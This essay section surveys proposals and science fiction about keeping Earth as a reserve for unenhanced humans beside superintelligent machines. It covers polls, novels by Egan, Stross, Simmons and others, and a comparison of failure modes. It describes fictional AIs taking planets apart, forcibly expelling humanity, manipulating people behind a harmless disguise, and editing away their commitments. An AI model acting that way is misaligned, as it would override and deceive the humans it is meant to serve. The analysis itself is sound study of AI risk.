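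Even these could shrink. Shulman argues in the interview that parents would come to prefer robot nannies, which would never be tired or cruel and would know what had worked for millions of other children. Parents could adjust how attached the child became to the nanny. A parent who turned down a robot nanny would know that the child was getting worse care, at least by the usual measures. Many would probably turn it down anyway, because they want to raise their children themselves.

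Moravec is more relaxed and thinks the human past "prepared us well for lives as idle rich", because in a good climate hunter-gatherers could find several days' food in an afternoon of picking berries or fishing. He also sees a hint of the future in Switzerland, where people live comfortably and see little reason to change. But hunter-gatherers' families needed the food they brought back, and most Swiss adults have jobs. His examples show that people can be happy with less work, but not that they can be happy when nobody needs anything they do.

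A strict reserve might offer more meaningful work than a generous one, because without robots, people would still need human nurses and builders. Residents would have to accept slower and poorer services, knowing that better ones were available elsewhere.

### What people say they want

There is little evidence on public opinion. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, collected answers from 14,866 people to questions that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, including "Do you want superintelligence?" and "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" The respondents chose to take part, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

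Survey respondents also picked which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. In Conn's summary, humans and uploads live together peacefully in two of them, the libertarian utopia and an egalitarian utopia that abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. None of the twelve gives Earth to biological humans and space to digital minds, so respondents could not choose that arrangement.

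The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a more representative poll. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which favours strict rules on AI, gave 2,000 American adults short descriptions of the main terms and surveyed them between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In the survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Among reasons against advanced AI, respondents rated human extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest. A secure reserve would address the risk of extinction, but its inhabitants could still be enfeebled, and someone else would hold most of the power.

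*AI Principles* (2026) polled 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7%. Polls like this leave out most of the people with a stake in Earth. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and no poll can include the people who would be born in a reserve.

People's answers to a question about a reserve would depend heavily on its wording. The same agreement could be described as "humans keep Earth forever", which sounds like a guarantee, or "humans give up every other planet and star", which sounds like a surrender. People might also answer differently if they knew whether they would have an income, how many children they could have and whether they could leave.

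## Earth left to unenhanced humans in science fiction

Novelists have worked out life on a reserved Earth in more detail than most of the people who propose one. They have to decide who the neighbours are, what those neighbours want and why they haven't already taken the planet, while a proposal can omit who would guarantee the arrangement. Their books are therefore useful for finding problems that a proposal has missed, but not for judging how likely those problems are, because a story usually needs something to go wrong. The novelist Charles Stross, who wrote one of these books and co-wrote another, made a similar point when he said that science fiction authors are entertainers and "not futurists", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in 2023.

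### An agreement that held until a star collapsed

In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), people begin moving into software in the late 21st century. By 2975, when the story opens, most of humanity are "citizens", software minds who live in communities called polises, which run on hidden computers. A smaller group of software minds, the gleisners, have humanlike robot bodies, and most of them live in space. The "fleshers", who still have biological bodies, live on Earth.

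Egan implies that the gleisners agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers to avoid conflict. No guardian AI enforces this agreement. Earth is not strictly for humans, since at least one polis is buried under the Siberian tundra, but polis citizens mostly care about mathematics and rarely think about the surface. They can have whatever they like in virtual worlds that use few resources, and they dismiss the gleisners' plans to colonise other stars as fit only for "bacteria with spaceships".

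The peace in Egan's fiction depends on the digital minds no longer wanting to expand, which leaves them with little use for Earth. A single polis that did want to expand could have ended the arrangement. People who propose a reserve cannot count on real digital minds lacking that desire.

Some fleshers, called "statics", keep the natural human genome, while "exuberants" have altered their genes to resist disease, think better or live in the sea. The ancestors of one group, the dream apes, bred out the capacity for speech. The fleshers now differ too much to form a global civilisation, and Bridgers alter their own minds to serve as a chain of interpreters between them. Egan's Earth has no test of membership, so nobody has to leave for changing too much.

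They need to act together when a gleisner astronomer on the Moon discovers that two neutron stars have spiralled into each other, seven million years earlier than predicted. The radiation will reach Earth within four days. Citizens can think roughly 800 times as fast as fleshers, so four days could feel like nearly nine years to them, but they still have to persuade the fleshers at flesher speed. Two citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, go to a conference on Earth and urge people to upload or at least take shelter.

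A static diplomat stirs up suspicion that the visitors have come to trick or force everyone into the polises. The suspicion is wrong but understandable. The uploading machines take a person's body apart as they record the brain, and people who had spent centuries avoiding this would distrust strangers who gave them four days to accept it. The burst wrecks the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction, and most of the fleshers die. The polises and gleisners survive because their hardware can withstand radiation, and some of them spend the next few years offering to upload the surviving fleshers.

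Afterwards, Inoshiro is so traumatised that he adopts an "outlook", a self-reinforcing set of beliefs that stops him caring about the physical world. Kind digital minds that protect Earth might do the same, because caring about people who suffer and die is painful and a mind that can edit itself can stop caring. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making digital minds that want to uphold an agreement with humans. Their makers would also have to make them want to keep that desire, so that they don't edit it out.

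### The last rocky planet

In Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), no agreement sets Earth aside for biological humans. The book first appeared as nine magazine stories between 2001 and 2004, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* calls it the "fullest attempt yet in sf" to show what a technological singularity would do to human life. Its first digital minds are uploaded lobsters. *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022) describes them as wanting to escape humanity's interference. They go to work in space, where machine growth soon far outpaces human industry.

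*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a forum essay, collects Stross's passages on the fate of the planets. Around the middle of the century, machines have dismantled Mercury and enclosed the Sun in a cloud of computers. They leave a belt open in the plane of the planets so that Earth's sunlight does not change, though real builders would struggle to keep it clear. Eight in ten people have joined the new civilisation. About two billion mostly unmodified humans stay behind walls and firewalls, where little news reaches them, and they mistake the acceleration outside for a collapse.

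By the 2070s the machines are dismantling Venus, Mars and the Moon as well, with Earth "preserved for now like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". In the 2080s the unfinished shells of computers darken the sky, and plants get too little light. Most people with bodies still live on Earth, but anyone who understands the situation is trying to reach Saturn before the "Vile Offspring", the posthuman minds of the inner Solar System, recycle the planet. Soon a net of space elevators around the equator lifts Earth's matter into orbit.

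Nobody has promised to spare Earth from the Vile Offspring, and it survives only while they have easier rock to use. In Stross's Solar System the giant planets would take thousands of years to dismantle, so once the other rocky planets are gone, Earth holds most of the easily available rock that is left. Although Earth's sunlight matters less to the machines as they spread, its rock matters more until they can mine the giant planets or reach other stars.

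Property law doesn't help either. The machines trade under a system called Economics 2.0, and a person cannot really take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Travellers who come home after some decades find themselves bankrupt. Hanson hopes machines will apply the same law to humans as to one another. Stross's machines have a working economy, but humans cannot understand it well enough to defend what they own.

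The refugees find a second reserve on cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. Stross describes its terms in a guide for new arrivals, which covers more than most of the non-fiction proposals do:

- food, air, housing and power are free,
- residents can become citizens, vote and serve on juries,
- anyone may leave,
- the city has a duty to defend its people against attack.

The society is richer than any in history but, according to the guide, "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors". Aineko, a superintelligence that began as the family's robot cat and likes the company of human-level minds, runs the city. In a later blog post, Stross described Aineko as a calculating AI that keeps the shape of a cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a toy. The people on Saturn have therefore badly misjudged their guardian, although they live on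 good terms.

They also vote against leaving the Solar System. Amber, one of the main characters, campaigns to take everyone beyond the reach of the Vile Offspring, but loses to a party that wants to stay. The right to leave a reserve does little to protect people who, like these voters, don't believe they are in danger.

Opinions differ on how bleak the book is. Stross has said that most of humanity dies in the background and that people end up as "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo". According to *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, the book is about as hopeful as a coherent story can be if many powers compete and nobody builds a friendly AI strong enough to set permanent safeguards. The essay also assesses the book as evidence, noting that Stross was not trying to achieve a political result, which removes one source of bias, but had to tell a story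 that human readers could follow, which adds another.

### A planet with its own beam of sunlight

In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which Stross wrote with Doctorow, similar machines spare Earth. About a billion people remain there in the late 21st century, most of them content. Those who were not content have joined the uploaded minds, whose machinery forms a cloud thick enough to hide the Sun. A single beam of sunlight gets through and follows Earth around its orbit.

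The uploaded minds have mostly lost interest in Earth, but now and then they send it designs for inventions that could destroy whole industries or cultures. Somebody on Earth is always willing to build them. To limit the damage, a Tech Jury Service picks people at random to examine each invention and decide whether to release it. The hero, Huw, is a Welshman who hates technology and has to serve on a jury.

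In Doctorow and Stross's book, people can live with a great deal of new technology and still count as those who stayed behind on Earth. In the opening scene, Huw wakes up in a bathtub in a room that was not a bathroom when he fell asleep, because his friend's house rearranges itself.

An invention can change life on Earth without anyone crossing the border, a problem that the jury addresses but a treaty about land and sunlight would miss. A reserve that imported medicines designed by digital minds would need something like the jury. But ordinary people would have trouble judging a machine designed by a far cleverer mind, especially if it had been designed to look harmless. Humans would have the same difficulty testing a superintelligent guardian.

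In the Locus interview *Charles Stross* (2011), Stross dates the start of the collaboration to 2003 or 2004, when he was still publishing the later stories of *Accelerando*. He thus worked on two books, begun within a few years of each other, in which clouds of machines surround the Sun. The machines starve Earth's plants of light in one book and send Earth a beam in the other. The books presumably differ because a comedy about a reluctant juror needed an Earth for the juror to live on, not because Stross had changed his mind about what machines would do.

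### Leaving at death

In Neal Stephenson's *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), the digital minds are the dead, so the living have no reserve in the usual sense. A billionaire called Dodge becomes brain-dead during a routine medical procedure, and his friends follow his will by having his brain preserved and later scanned, which destroys it. Years later, his grandniece runs the scan as an experiment. The resulting mind remembers almost nothing, but it builds a virtual world. Scanning becomes popular once analysts infer from the data traffic that the scanned dead are living in a kind of medieval fantasy, and the digital afterlife grows as the number of living people falls.

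Around 60 million people die each year. If all of them entered such an afterlife, the digital dead would outnumber today's eight billion living people after about 130 years, even if nobody made copies. But these people would have died anyway, so the living population would shrink only if people had fewer children or chose to die earlier. A good afterlife could encourage both. For example, people who expected to spend centuries in it might save for the computers that would run it rather than for a family.

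In Stephenson's book, the living have a power that they lack in most proposals, because someone on Earth has to pay for the computers. Rich donors pay at first. El, a dying billionaire who funds much of the system, thinks Dodge has built a dull world and uses too much computing power. After El dies, he conquers the virtual world with help from his private data centres and has its people worship him. Whoever pays for the hardware can therefore decide what happens to the minds running on it, at least until those minds have machines of their own to maintain it.

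Publishers Weekly complained that both of Stephenson's worlds "simplistically replicate present-day societal power structures". Assuming that these structures persist may be a weakness in a novel about the distant future, but it is more reasonable for the early years of uploading, when companies and investors would own the computers.

### Keepers who die and a keeper with another aim

In Dan Simmons's *Ilium* (2003) and *Olympos* (2005), about 300,000 "old-style" humans live on an Earth where everything is done for them. Robots serve them, and a clinic in orbit makes them young again every twenty years. The post-humans who arranged this claimed to be keeping a stable herd of one million, but they allowed each woman only one child, which would halve the population in each generation and reduce a million people to one after twenty generations.

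Old-style humans have forgotten nearly everything. Harman, who is 99, has taught himself to read. The only other person who can read is Savi, a woman from an earlier age who has slept through most of the past 1,400 years. The others can see the post-humans' rings in the sky but don't know exactly what they are. Savi calls them "eloi", after the pretty, helpless people in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*.

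In Dan Simmons's novels *Ilium* and *Olympos*, the post-humans who looked after the unenhanced humans on Earth are gone. Some have become Greek gods who restage the Trojan War, and a monster called Caliban has killed the rest. The robots that serve the humans are also dangerous, because an old empire programmed them to kill. The humans eventually make crossbows and search old stores for rifles.

Simmons names his friendliest machines "moravecs", after Hans Moravec. They live mostly on the moons of Jupiter and study the culture of the humans who sent them there. One is an expert on Shakespeare and another loves Proust. They have the curiosity about their origins that Moravec hoped machines would have, but they could study human culture even if no humans were alive.

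In Brian Aldiss's story *Neanderthal Planet*, machines run Manhattan and keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve. At first the machines are not curious about the humans and ignore them unless someone wanders out. One man, a writer, knows he is on a reserve, unlike the people in Bernal's human zoo. He escapes although he knows it is useless, and the machines question him because they cannot understand why he bothered.

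In Orion's Arm, a fictional setting built online by volunteers, an AI called GAIA protects Earth by removing nearly everybody from it. Plagues of runaway technology have damaged much of the Solar System. GAIA, far more powerful than any other mind of its time, announces the "Great Expulsion" in about 2590, year 621 of a calendar that starts with the first Moon landing. In the war that follows, GAIA has human supporters as well as enemies, and its drones attack people holding out on artificial icebergs in the Ross Sea. After seven years, the opposing government retreats to the Moon.

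The expulsion takes twenty years and leaves only a few tens of millions of people on Earth. To remove today's eight billion people in that time, GAIA would have to send away more than a million a day. They would also need somewhere to go, but the colonies in this setting regard people, goods and even data as possible carriers of plague. GAIA helps some of them leave for good. According to Orion's Arm's *GAIA Arks and the Reach of GAIA*, it launches several dozen ships to other stars by the year 720 and supplies many more with fuel and a push from its beams. Moravec's emigrants would get similar help but would leave by choice.

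In Orion's Arm, the people who remain on Earth, the Children of Gaia, seem to live quite peacefully. Some are hunter-gatherers with a few advanced tools, and others hold what look like religious rites around GAIA's larger machines. A third group tries to copy the swarms of machines that repair the ecosystem, though observers suspect that their help makes almost no difference. People elsewhere eventually turn the expulsion into a legend. *Earthdance* (Bowers, 2009) describes a dance that leaves out the war and instead has GAIA tell the children of Earth that it is time to leave their childhood home.

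Stross used a similar expulsion in *Singularity Sky* and its sequel *Iron Sunrise* (2004), in which a new superintelligence scatters much of humanity across the galaxy without asking.

### The arrangements compared

| Work | Who lives on Earth | Who guards it | Terms | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diaspora* | Fleshers, both natural and genetically altered | Nobody; the gleisners keep an old agreement | Fleshers keep the surface and may upload | A burst of radiation kills most of them |
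| *Accelerando* | At first, about two billion mostly unmodified people | Nobody | None | Machines block the light, then start to take the planet apart |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | About a billion people | Human juries, against new inventions only | A beam of sunlight; anyone may join the cloud | Dangerous designs keep arriving |
| *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* | The living | Nobody | The living maintain the computers and join the dead when they die | The living dwindle |
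| *Ilium* and *Olympos* | About 300,000 people | Post-humans, through robots and a clinic | Long youth, no work, one child per woman | The keepers die, and the people have forgotten how to manage alone |
| Orion's Arm | A few tens of millions of people | GAIA | Those who stay live lightly on the land | GAIA expels everyone else |

### Which failures the proposals address

In *Accelerando*, demand for matter destroys Earth. Non-fiction writers have considered this danger most, and to prevent it they suggest a guardian AI, laws inside the machines, a large majority of friendly digital minds, or payment from a luckier civilisation. In Stross's novel, the minds in charge also keep changing. The Vile Offspring of the 2080s are less openly hostile than earlier generations and much harder to understand. A promise from the minds of 2050 would have given little protection by then unless it also bound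 their successors, which is the problem that Finnveden and colleagues try to solve.

Few proposals deal with natural disasters. Bostrom's reserve would probably survive a burst like Egan's because it covers a whole galaxy, and Harry suggests a swarm to shield Earth. A guardian like the Sysop could also prepare shelters. But an agreement that only required the neighbours to keep away would not have protected Egan's fleshers even if everyone had obeyed it. It would need an exception for emergencies, and people on Earth who could check a warning for themselves and whom both sides already trusted, because four days' warning is too short to build that trust.

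Moravec and Yudkowsky both expect some people to leave, and neither treats this as a failure. If everyone who leaves is glad they did, the promise has worked even though fewer people live on the reserve. Those who remain may still suffer if there are too few people to run a hospital or if their children can't find partners. Proposals could promise that robots would maintain services however few people remained.

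GAIA shows the danger of telling a guardian to protect the wrong thing. Baum and Owe would preserve Earth partly because a living planet may be valuable in itself, and Lovelock hoped machines would look after the plants and plankton that keep Earth cool. A powerful AI with either aim might decide that the planet would be better off with fewer humans. Yudkowsky's Sysop protects individuals, and *Sanctuary for Humans* makes its promise to people, so both avoid this mistake. A guardian could still protect people by moving them somewhere safer, so its instructions would also have to include their right to stay.

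None of the proposals adequately addresses the problem in *Ilium*, where the humans have forgotten how to live without their keepers. Moravec's citizens would live on taxes from robot companies, with robots as their doctors and police, and after a few generations they might be no better prepared than Simmons's eloi. Schools could teach farming and medicine, but people rarely stay good at work they never have to do. A reserve could require some communities to run their own farms and clinics without robots, but their members would have to accept worse care than their neighbours to prepare for a breakdown that might never happen.
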